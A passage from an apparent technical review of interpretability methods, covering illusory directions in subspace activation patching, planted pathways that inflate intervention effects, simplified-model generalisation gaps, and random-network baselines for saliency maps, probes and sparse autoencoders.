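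*SAGE* (2025) objects that labels written in a single pass often go untested and miss latents that respond to several distinct patterns, as happened with neuron 221. *DECODE* describes a hypothetical case in which two latents respond to arbitrary subsets of mathematical vocabulary. Either one would probably look like a mathematics latent based on its top examples.

Some labels do hold up. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined a latent in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed to respond to hallucinated statements. Its top examples in a second body of text fitted the same description. GPT-5 then used the description to predict the latent's activation on 24 held-out cases, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the real values. Sixteen of the cases covered the whole range of activation, so this is a better test than another list of the top ten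 examples, but it covers only one latent.

### Choosing a direction for its effect

An intervention can also mislead, even though it shows what happens to the output and so should be safer than reading sentences. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this can happen if the researcher chooses the direction because of its effect.

The method in question is *subspace activation patching*. Unlike an ordinary interchange intervention, it copies only the part of a component's activation that lies along a chosen direction. If a is the activation on the source input, b is the activation on the receiving input and v is a direction of length one, then

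patched activation = b + (v·a − v·b) v

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has one input x and three hidden units. The hidden units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is their sum with weights (0, 2, 1), which equals x. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

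Suppose a researcher patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, so a = (5, 0, 5) and b = (1, 0, 1). She tries the direction halfway between the first two units, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). Then v·a − v·b = 4/√2, and multiplying this by v gives (2, 2, 0). Adding that to b gives the patched activation (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

| Direction | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
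|---|---|---|
| No patch | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second combined | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

The combined direction passes the test exactly as well as the third unit. The first unit's value differs between the two runs, and the patch transfers part of that difference to the second unit, which passes it to the output. No real input activates the second unit. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit's direction *disconnected* and the second's *dormant*.

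Language models allow many such combinations. An MLP block in GPT-2 small uses a matrix to map the activations of 3,072 neurons to 768 output numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space are disconnected from the output.

The team looked for a real case in indirect object identification, the task where Kristi gives somebody a mango. Earlier work had suggested that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the MLP block in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. The team used distributed alignment search to find one direction for this signal in that MLP block and another in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They measured what percentage of the model's preference for the right name, in log odds, each patch removed. A figure above 100% means the patch reversed the preference on average.

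| What the patch copies | MLP block, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer, yet copying one direction within it removed nearly half of the model's preference for that answer. Most of that effect disappeared when the team removed the direction's disconnected part, which cannot influence the output by itself. The direction in the residual stream did not depend on such a part. No part of the residual stream is strictly disconnected, so the team tested this by removing whatever the three main name-copying heads do not read. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the test sentences had new names, objects, places and templates. The team also searched with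 random weights in place of the MLP block's own, and found a direction with an even larger effect.

Makelov and colleagues reported a similar result for facts in GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For each of 40 pairs of facts, they trained a direction for patching one fact into the other, so that a patch from a sentence about the Colosseum would make the model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Many of these patches succeeded, but almost none did when they removed the disconnected part of the direction or patched the whole MLP activation instead. This may explain why researchers can change a fact by making a small edit to one MLP block's weights, even in a block that does not seem to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35, they showed, such an edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, and its effect again depends on the disconnected part. A successful edit is therefore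 poor evidence that the fact was stored in that block.

### The reply from the method's inventors

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. In their view, Makelov and colleagues had discovered ordinary facts about distributed representations.

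They first applied the test for illusions to the toy network's third unit, which everybody agrees is the right answer. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the third unit keeps only 20% of its effect and the test would classify it as an illusion. The combined direction keeps 40% by the same calculation, so the test wrongly ranks it above the third unit.

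These percentages depend on leaving the remainder at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescaled it to length one. With rescaling, both directions in the toy network reduce to the same vector and keep their whole effect. The test therefore doesn't distinguish the right direction from the wrong one in this network, with or without rescaling. The objection is weaker for GPT-2, where the connected part of the space has 768 dimensions instead of one and the test did separate the two learned directions. But Wu and colleagues are still right that a good direction will usually have a disconnected part, because nothing keeps the activations from real inputs out of directions that the next step ignores.

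They also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, on a task that GPT-2 gets right 91.6% of the time, and they would read this as a failure to find anything. A patch can cause a seemingly large change in log odds without changing any answers. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the model's preference for it.

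That example is more extreme than the real case. GPT-2 gives the right name odds of about 33 to 1 on average, and removing 46.7% of the log odds would reduce them to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that four heads write the signal, so a patch to a single component could rarely change the answer. The shift was real, but a reader who looked only at accuracy would not have been fooled by it.

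The criticism of the experiment on facts is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that this only finds a direction that returns the other sentence's answer, and that the direction would probably not work for any other facts. The experiment on names used held-out sentences, but those do not fix this problem in the experiment on facts.

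The two teams agree on more than you would expect from the titles. Wu and colleagues found the order of the names in the residual stream after layer 8, with 70% accuracy, and hardly any trace of it in the MLP block. The teams still disagree about whether the direction in the MLP block is a mistake or a discovery. It may be one of two real signals that normally cancel out, in which case the patch exposes something true about the network. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility, and they show that rotating the toy network's hidden units makes the combined direction look like the natural one and the third unit look like a mixture. They consider it unlikely in GPT-2 because such cancelling pairs would have to exist in nearly every MLP block that sits between two communicating components. Their best evidence seems to be the result with random weights, since a block with random weights has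 not learned to represent anything about names.

### Planted pathways and inflated effects

Later researchers have mostly treated the problem as real and tried to avoid it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) chooses directions for their statistical independence rather than the size of their effect, and patches only the residual stream. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) looks at the broader problem of common interventions producing activations unlike any that real inputs produce. Some of these activations are harmless, but others switch on pathways the network doesn't normally use.

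In an ordinary model, nobody knows which convincing explanations are wrong. Liu and Chen (2026) addressed this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every prompt in the benchmark, but an unusual activation can trigger them. Disabling the pathways shows which successful interventions depended on them.

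Liu and Chen then ran distributed alignment search on the altered models. One task was to continue "The king from Paris said that" with the right pronoun. For three of the four kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions on this task worked mainly through the planted pathways. On subject-verb agreement, where the model's own signal is strong, the share was 7% or less in GPT-2 but between 46% and 76% in the two largest models. The search optimizes only for the right answer, and nothing in that objective favors the network's usual way of producing it.

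On the pronoun task, two standard measures of how unusual activations are at the place of the patch did worse than guessing at identifying successes that relied on planted pathways, because these successes were closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. Penalising unusual activity in later layers worked better. In GPT-2, the only model where Liu and Chen tried this, it reduced the share of successes through those three kinds of pathway from nearly all to under 5%.

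Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, attribute much of the problem to the training objective. Copying the whole activation involves no training, so its effect shows what the network itself produces there. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If one direction has a larger effect than the whole activation, the remaining directions must therefore have a combined effect in the opposite direction. In the layer-8 MLP block, the learned direction scored 46.7% and the whole activation scored −8%, so the rest would account for roughly −55%.

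A search that rewards larger effects will tend to pick a direction that leaves out the parts of the activation that counteract the effect. At one verb in a film review, a direction trained this way moved Qwen2.5-0.5B's answer about 8.5 times as far as the whole activation did. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the whole activation's effect.

On CausalGym, a benchmark of methods for finding causally important directions, distributed alignment search typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code mixed up token positions on 19 of the 29 tasks. With the error corrected, distributed alignment search still scored higher than copying the whole activation on all 19, at every model size they re-ran. They concluded that its lead reflects inflated effects rather than a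 better choice of location.

They recommend reporting the effect of the whole activation next to that of any learned direction, which takes only a few extra runs of the model. This comparison would have exposed the direction in the MLP block, but not the combined direction in the toy network, which has exactly the same effect as copying the whole hidden layer.

### Testing only on familiar inputs

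Researchers often simplify a network before they interpret it, for instance by keeping only the main directions of variation in its activations. They then check whether the simplified version gives the same answers as the original. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, showed how much this check depends on which test inputs are used.

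Friedman and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers to predict the next closing bracket in strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. They then made a simplified model by keeping as few as four dimensions of the numbers that determine where the second layer attends. On new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. An explanation of the algorithm based on those four dimensions would therefore have underestimated how well the network handles unfamiliar patterns.

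A different simplification erred in the other direction. Friedman and colleagues forced each position to attend to a single earlier bracket. The simplified model matched the original well except on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where it slightly exceeded the original's accuracy of about 75%.

Their explanation is that the main directions capture coarse properties, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, which are enough for familiar strings. Finer distinctions account for little of the variation between activations, so the simplification drops them, but the network needs them for harder cases.

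The problem also appeared in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified versions matched the original models' predictions less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, though more deeply nested Java made no noticeable difference. The gaps were largest when a model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. After the team simplified one attention head that seems to do this copying, agreement on repeated words was 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages.

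As with the non-linear alignment maps, more test data of the same kind would not have revealed any of this. Friedman and colleagues left open whether the gaps are as large in big language models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work from 2025 in which circuits and SAEs also often failed to generalise, so the problem is not limited to brackets or to these simplifications.

### How often the methods fail

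One valid counterexample shows that a method can return a wrong explanation, so success with the method is not sufficient evidence by itself. It doesn't show how often the method fails, because people looking for counterexamples also select their cases. Makelov and colleagues chose the layer-8 MLP block because earlier work suggested that it played no part in the task, and Liu and Chen installed their pathways on purpose. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked their neurons at random, so their figures are genuine rates, but only for one layer of one model from 2018.

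Makelov and colleagues argue that illusory directions should be common. Suppose two components communicate through the residual stream, with an unused MLP block between them. The signal also reaches the block's neurons, where some of it will fall along disconnected directions. The block's output matrix can produce any vector, including one that the second component would read as the signal. The block therefore has both ingredients of the illusion. This is a good reason to expect such directions in many blocks, but it doesn't show how often researchers mistake them for directions the model actually uses.

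Liu and Chen looked for signs of this in unmodified models. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons working outside their normal range. They found more suspicious cases when they barred the search from the most obvious directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 such successes on subject-verb agreement showed the warning sign, though they can't confirm that these used a wrong mechanism. In Pythia-6.9B, none of 2,232 did, which fits Wu and colleagues' view that genuine signals are spread over many directions. The same measure detected 80% to 94% of the successes that relied on the more visible kinds of planted pathway, but at most 2.6% of those that relied on unusual combinations of normal values. The true share could therefore be well above 0.8%.

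Tanyel and Ayvaz found 4,630 places in six small models where copying the whole activation had no clear effect in the expected direction. At 4,300 of them, a trained direction did have such an effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of about 4% of the effect of changing the entire input.

The two counts are compatible because they measure different things. Liu and Chen started from interventions that had changed the model's answer and checked whether later neurons behaved abnormally. Tanyel and Ayvaz counted any reliable effect at places where the network seems to carry no relevant signal. A researcher who trains a direction only where copying the whole activation already works probably has a fairly low risk of this error. If she trains one at every layer and position and reports each place where it has an effect, she will almost certainly report some places that the network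 does not use.

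## Probes and saliency maps tested on random networks

Running a method on a null model, such as BERT with random weights, takes almost no ingenuity, whereas building a counterexample requires first finding a way the method can mislead. If a probe predicts sentiment about equally well from the random BERT and the trained one, its score is no evidence that the trained one learned anything about sentiment.

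As with shuffled data, a researcher has to repeat her whole search, including any choice among layers, on every random network before computing a p-value with the simulation formula given earlier.

### What each null model tests

Randomising every weight is only one option. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends several null models, each of which answers a different question.

| Null model | What stays the same | Question |
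|---|---|---|
| Full reinitialisation | Architecture and inputs | Would an untrained network of this shape score as well? |
| Random blocks with trained embeddings | Also the learned vector for each token | Do the layers add anything to the token vectors? |
| Random rotation of a layer's activations | Distances and angles between activations | Does the finding depend on these particular neurons? |
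| Shuffled labels | The network and its inputs | Would the procedure score well if the labels had nothing to do with the text? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Whatever the network had learned by then | At what stage of training did the structure appear? |

None of these null models requires training a new network, and several need at most one run of the existing one. But a null model is useful only if it suits the claim being tested. For instance, rotating the activations can't change the score of an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights in the same way gives identical predictions. Rotation can still test a claim about a single neuron, because it mixes the neurons together.

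Interventions need their own null models. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses two to test a direction that changes a model's output. A random direction with the same statistics as real activations shows whether any typical direction would have this effect, and a direction fitted to shuffled labels shows whether the fitting procedure alone would produce it. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), which concerns models of brain recordings, ties each control to a specific claim, and passing a later control doesn't make up for failing an earlier one.

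A researcher who picks a null model after seeing the scores adds a forking path. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tried eight candidate controls per model to see which accounted for the gap between trained and random layers. Because it tried eight, it treats a match as consistent with an explanation but not as proof of it.

### Saliency maps that survive randomisation

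The best-known early use of random networks was to test *saliency maps*, which colour the pixels of an image by how much they supposedly matter to a classifier's decision. The simplest map uses the gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. *Guided backpropagation* sets negative values to zero as it traces the gradient back through the network, and its maps look much cleaner.

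For *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, in 17 stages from the output down to the input. The gradient maps changed substantially, but the guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, even when no learned weights were left. Maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after several stages, but their rank correlation with the original maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, provided the team kept the positive and negative signs. A researcher who judged these maps by eye, or by absolute values, would have missed the change.

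In a second test, the team shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as though the network had learned to classify digits.

Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no training. They showed why the two look alike in a network with one layer of small filters. The gradient at a pixel in such a network depends only on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform area, so the map is flat there, but the pattern changes at an edge. Maps from integrated gradients look right for a different reason, which is that they roughly multiply the gradient by the image, so the image stays visible in the map even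 when the gradient is noise.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could explain the result. If a picture contains one centred object, the map for a random network may highlight it because nothing else is there, and the correct map for the trained network would highlight it too. They made images that paired two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a particular group. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random one, so the method passed the sanity check.

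Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) made two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. First, a method that returned pure noise would get an almost perfect score, because two noise maps have nothing in common. Second, randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can make it matter, so a good map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did better than the plain gradient. They concluded that the test should not be used to rank methods.

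The second objection applies to partly randomised networks. It can't explain why a map persists when every layer is random, although Yona and Greenfeld's objection can. Guided backpropagation evidently does respond to the weights on some tasks, but on an ordinary photograph of one object, the kind of image on which people had found it convincing, its map reveals little about what the network learned. Researchers still apply the check to new methods, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

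### Probes on untrained encoders

Researchers probing language models found the same problem at about the same time. *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced ten probing tasks for sentence representations. On several, including one about which words a sentence contains, untrained networks did better than many trained ones.

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained probes on the activations of LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. The probes labelled words by part of speech and by a finer set of 1,327 grammatical categories. With all the labelled sentences available for training, the probe on an untrained LSTM was only 3 percentage points less accurate than the probe on the best trained LSTM for parts of speech, and 8 points less accurate for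 the finer categories. With 1% of the sentences, it was less accurate than the probe on any trained LSTM, and less accurate than giving each word its most common label.

Their explanation was that the probe had memorised combinations of words and their labels. To check, they trained probes to identify neighbouring words from an activation. Probes did better on the untrained LSTM than on any trained one, so the untrained LSTM preserved the words particularly well. *No Training Required* (2019) similarly found that random sentence encoders are a strong baseline, and attributed much of the success of trained encoders to the word vectors they start from.

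Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring memorisation directly. Their *control task* gives each word a random label and uses that label wherever the word occurs. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only succeed by recognising the word and memorising its label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

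A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, labelled parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered part-of-speech accuracy by a tenth of a point.

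Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo's two layers with an untrained network that ran on ELMo's own word vectors. These are the results for linear probes, in percent:

| Activations | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

ELMo's second layer beats an untrained network by 0.3 points in accuracy and 10.8 points in selectivity. A researcher who looked only at accuracy could conclude that training added almost nothing. Hewitt and Liang favour the interpretation based on selectivity. Words are harder to identify in the second layer, so a probe that labels them just as accurately must be using something other than word identity.

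This seems right for ELMo, but selectivity depends on more than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that the control labels are random only with respect to grammar, since they depend on the word, which the activations encode. Its own probe, which works by prompting the model, scored 74.48% on a control task and would have counted as the least selective of those compared, although other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that needs no random labels. It measures how compactly one could encode the real labels given the activations, which accounts for the effort needed to reach a given accuracy.

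Shuffling the labels example by example, as in the table of null models, is a weaker test than a control task. Such labels have no pattern to learn, so even a powerful probe will do no better than chance on new examples. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a probe that could combine information from many tokens predicted the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, with 87.98% accuracy, compared with 31.85% for a linear probe. The stronger probe was at chance when trained on random labels. A probe capable of working out the answers itself would also fail on random labels, so this result doesn't justify the paper's inference that the probe reads out information instead of doing extra computation of its own. Training the same probe on a randomised copy of the network would be more informative, though it would take a lot of compute for a model this large.

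*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) matches its controls more closely to the suspected problem. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control measures how well a probe can do this by giving each position a fixed random label. The other shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, all 50 main probes did better than the shuffled-label control.

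### Three tests against 100 random networks

In the *Dead Salmons* demonstration with an untrained BERT and 300 film-review sentences, the random activations that produced the chance correlations described earlier also let a simple probe predict sentiment with above-chance accuracy on held-out sentences. An effect like this may be large and repeatable, in which case no correction for multiple comparisons will remove it.

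The paper therefore compares trained models with 100 randomised ones on three tasks. For sentiment, it trains linear probes on each layer of BERT using 1,000 sentences. The probes did much better than guessing on every layer of the trained model, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The trained model's advantage over them tended to grow in the later layers.

The part-of-speech probes used 500 sentences and labelled single tokens. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, as earlier work had found. Only those layers did significantly better than the random networks, and their margin over the random networks was much smaller than their margin over a baseline that always chose the most common label.

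The third task repeats part of a well-known study of whether language models represent geography. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small model's activations on the places' names. The model was Pythia-160m, and the null networks kept its trained embeddings but had random weights in the blocks above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which means the probe explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After the random blocks, R² fell to about 0.38. The trained model scored slightly higher than the null networks in the early layers and about 25 standard deviations higher by the last layers.

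That last figure makes the gap look larger than it is, because it divides the gap by the spread among the null networks. If those networks all score nearly the same, a modest gap can be many standard deviations. The gap in R² is a better guide to how much the blocks contribute.

Testing every layer of BERT also involves multiple comparisons, on a small scale. With 100 null networks, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0099, but a Bonferroni correction for twelve layers lowers the threshold to 0.0042, so no layer could pass without at least 239 null networks. Comparing the best layer of the trained model with the best layer of each random network takes less computation because it is a single test.

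### Information already in the input

One objection is that a probe that finds sentiment in a random network may be correct. A film review that contains the word "awful" is probably unfavourable. A random network turns each word into a different vector, and the average of those vectors still carries a good deal of information about which words were present. The probe then learns which words go with which label. The activations do encode sentiment, so a report that claims only this is correct.

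Random networks do preserve their inputs well. Sutter and colleagues' proof relied on a transformer with random weights almost certainly giving different activations for different inputs, and *Layer-wise Input Recoverability* found that a layer with standard random weights is closer to invertible than one might expect. *Dead Salmons* accepts the objection and warns against concluding that BERT's outer layers lack information about parts of speech, since much of that information is already in the token embeddings and survives the random layers.

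For the stronger claim that the network learned or computed the property, the relevant quantity is the gain over the null:

gain = score on the trained network − average score on the null networks

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, call information *decodable* if a probe can extract it and *emergent* if it comes from the trained weights. To call information emergent, they require a gain over a random network of the same architecture. They trained four small language models, with 0.4 to 57 million non-embedding parameters, and tested whether the models represent who did what to whom in a sentence. The score is the percentage overlap between the predicted and correct answers.

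| Transformer blocks | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.2 | 26.1 |
| Pre-trained and frozen | 36.4 | 44.7 |
| Fine-tuned on the task | 44.6 | 65.8 |

In the largest model, 26.1 of the 44.7 points were available without pre-training the blocks, so the gain from pre-training is 18.6 points. Griffiths and Musolesi also divide this gain by the difference between the random and fine-tuned scores. The ratio falls from 0.60 in the smallest model to 0.47 in the largest, even though the gain rises from about 12 points to 19, because fine-tuning helps the larger models more. Pre-training therefore seems to matter more in larger models when measured by the gain, but less when measured by the ratio.

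The gain also depends on the null model. The geography test kept Pythia's trained embeddings, so it measures only what the blocks add. The embeddings' R² of 0.45 may itself be largely a product of training, so the small gain doesn't show that Pythia learned little geography. Randomizing the embeddings too would show how much of the 0.45 comes from the names alone, since the names of places in the same region often share pieces of words. Another baseline uses no network. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), which follows probes through pre-training, requires one of its probes to score at least ten percentage points higher than a classifier that uses only word frequencies.

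*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features in the individual dimensions of three somewhat larger models, with 4 to 7 billion parameters, and scored the features on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84 and randomised copies 0.60 to 0.68, so the random copies had between a third and a half of the trained models' advantage over chance. The paper attributes the copies' above-chance scores to similarities between token embeddings that survive random projections. Of 175 features, 11 reached a threshold of 0.75 in one random model and none did in the other two. The difference between trained and random models is large enough to be persuasive, but each model had only one random copy, and by the simulation formula one null network can't give a p-value below 0.5.

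### When a network fails to beat the null

A trained network may also fail to beat the null because the test is too weak to detect a real gain. To reach p < 0.05 against 100 random networks, a layer has to score higher than at least 96 of them. The random networks' scores vary, and the trained network's score is uncertain because it is measured on a limited number of sentences. An accuracy of 75% on 1,000 sentences has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a true gain of two points could easily go undetected. The rising trend in BERT's later layers is consistent with a small real gain, but chance could also produce it.

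More test sentences would make the result more precise. More training sentences might shrink the gain, because they make it easier for the probe to memorise words. In Zhang and Bowman's experiments, the untrained network nearly caught up with the trained ones when the probe had all the training data, and fell far behind when it had 1%. The sentiment result might therefore be different with a smaller training set, or with a task that a probe can't solve from the words alone. *Dead Salmons* suggests such a contrast for parts of speech. A claim that BERT's layers add nothing on sentiment would need a confidence interval for the gain that excludes any gain large enough to matter.

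## Sparse autoencoders tested against random baselines

An SAE isn't trained to detect a named property, so researchers can't score it by accuracy as they do a probe. They mostly rely on scores from a language model and measures of how well the SAE reconstructs activations. Researchers need null models for these scores as much as they do for probes.

### How researchers train and score an SAE

In its simplest form, an SAE learns by minimising

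L = average over activations of (‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|)

The first term penalises the gap between an activation vector x and its reconstruction x̂, the second penalises the activity fᵢ of each latent, and λ sets the balance between them. Neither term measures meaning or what the network later does with x. Researchers hope that an accurate and sparse description of the activations will also be the one the network uses.

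Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps the k most active latents for each token and sets the others to zero, BatchTopK keeps an average of k per token across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. The usual measure of reconstruction is *explained variance*, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always returning the mean activation.

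*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a collection of eight tests for SAEs, describes a typical procedure for scoring interpretability. GPT-4o mini reads texts that activate a latent, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description. It then receives 14 unmarked sequences in shuffled order. Ten are random, two activate the latent most strongly, and two are sampled in a way that favours high activation. The model predicts which sequences activate the latent using only the description, and the score is the share of correct predictions. If none of the random sequences activates the latent, a model that always answers "no" scores 10/14, or 71%, so a score of 80% is only about nine percentage points above that baseline.

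This is a form of *detection*, in which the model judges whole sequences. In *fuzzing*, the model sees a text with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens activate the latent. Both take less compute than the older method of predicting the activation at every token. Researchers often report the results as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

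A latent scores well if a language model can briefly describe when the latent is active. The score doesn't depend on whether the network learned the pattern or uses it.

### A trained SAE on a random network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs with the kind of check that Adebayo and colleagues had used on saliency maps. They trained TopK SAEs on several versions of each of five Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

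| Version | Weights in the blocks | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Randomised except embeddings | Noise | Learned |
| Fully randomised | Noise | Noise, fixed for each token |
| Step 0 | Pythia's own starting weights | Pythia's own starting embeddings |
| Control | Learned | New noise every time a token occurs |

In the two randomised versions, the noise in each matrix had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The control makes words impossible to recognise from their embeddings, so Heap and colleagues expected its latents to score at chance.

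They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B describe and score them. In Pythia-6.9b, the fuzzing scores of the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Detection scores followed a similar pattern. The randomised networks scored relatively low in Pythia-70m, but the gap narrowed in larger models. Their reconstruction measures were also closer to the trained network's than to the control's. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million made little difference in the two models they tried.

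These results show that a high average score is not enough to establish that training produced the latents. They don't show that trained and random networks score exactly the same, because the team estimated the uncertainty over several random seeds only for Pythia-70m, and samples of 100 latents could be too small to reveal a modest gap.

The latents themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activity is spread over different tokens, using the entropy

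H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation, over its top examples, that falls on token t. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of zero. In trained networks the entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later layers represent more abstract properties. In randomised networks it was generally lower and did not show this rise. One latent in a fully randomised Pythia-6.9b, for example, responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The language model described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something, which is a poor description of a very simple latent.

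The control had high entropy throughout, but its latents responded to many tokens with nothing in common, so high entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction. In the randomised networks, latents with higher entropy tended to have lower fuzzing scores. Only the trained network had latents that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions. That combination is better evidence of learning than either measure alone, but it would miss a latent that responds to "bank" only when the word means a financial institution. Such a latent has zero entropy because it responds to only one token, even though the network needs context to compute it. Heap and colleagues call their measure preliminary.

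Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Pythia-1B, with TopK SAEs of about 16,000 latents on layer 10. The trained network had only a slight advantage in interpretability, scored by detection, but a much clearer one on tests that use human labels. In *sparse probing*, a classifier predicts a labelled property, such as a person's profession, from one or a few latents. SAEs on the random network did about as well as single entries of the activation vector, or worse. The trained network also did better on *spurious correlation removal*. This test checks whether a classifier that confuses profession with gender gets better at recognising professions when a few gender latents are removed.

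The random network did better on one measure, *targeted probe perturbation*. The score is high if removing the latents most relevant to one class makes the probe for that class less accurate without doing the same to the other probes. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing networks on this measure, because probes on the random network start with lower accuracy. That seems only a partial explanation, since a probe that starts with lower accuracy also has less accuracy to lose. Perhaps the probes on the random network depend on a few words that indicate the class, so removing a few latents reduces their accuracy more.

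Probes given the whole activation vector were 94% accurate on the trained network and 84% accurate on the random one. As with the probes on BERT, much of the information was already in the input words.

### Why random networks score well

The simplest explanation is that single-token latents are easy to describe. In a forum thread on SAEs and the dead salmon, a contributor pointed out that all the random-network latents sampled in the appendix of an early version of Heap and colleagues' work were single-token latents. The thread also quotes Anthropic's 2023 test on a one-layer model with random weights. Anthropic found many latents for single tokens such as "span" and "nature", and others that responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code, for which it could not find sensible interpretations. Leo Gao, who had led work on scaling SAEs, blamed the scoring methods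 and was willing to bet that latents from random networks would be much worse in quality, a view the entropy results support.

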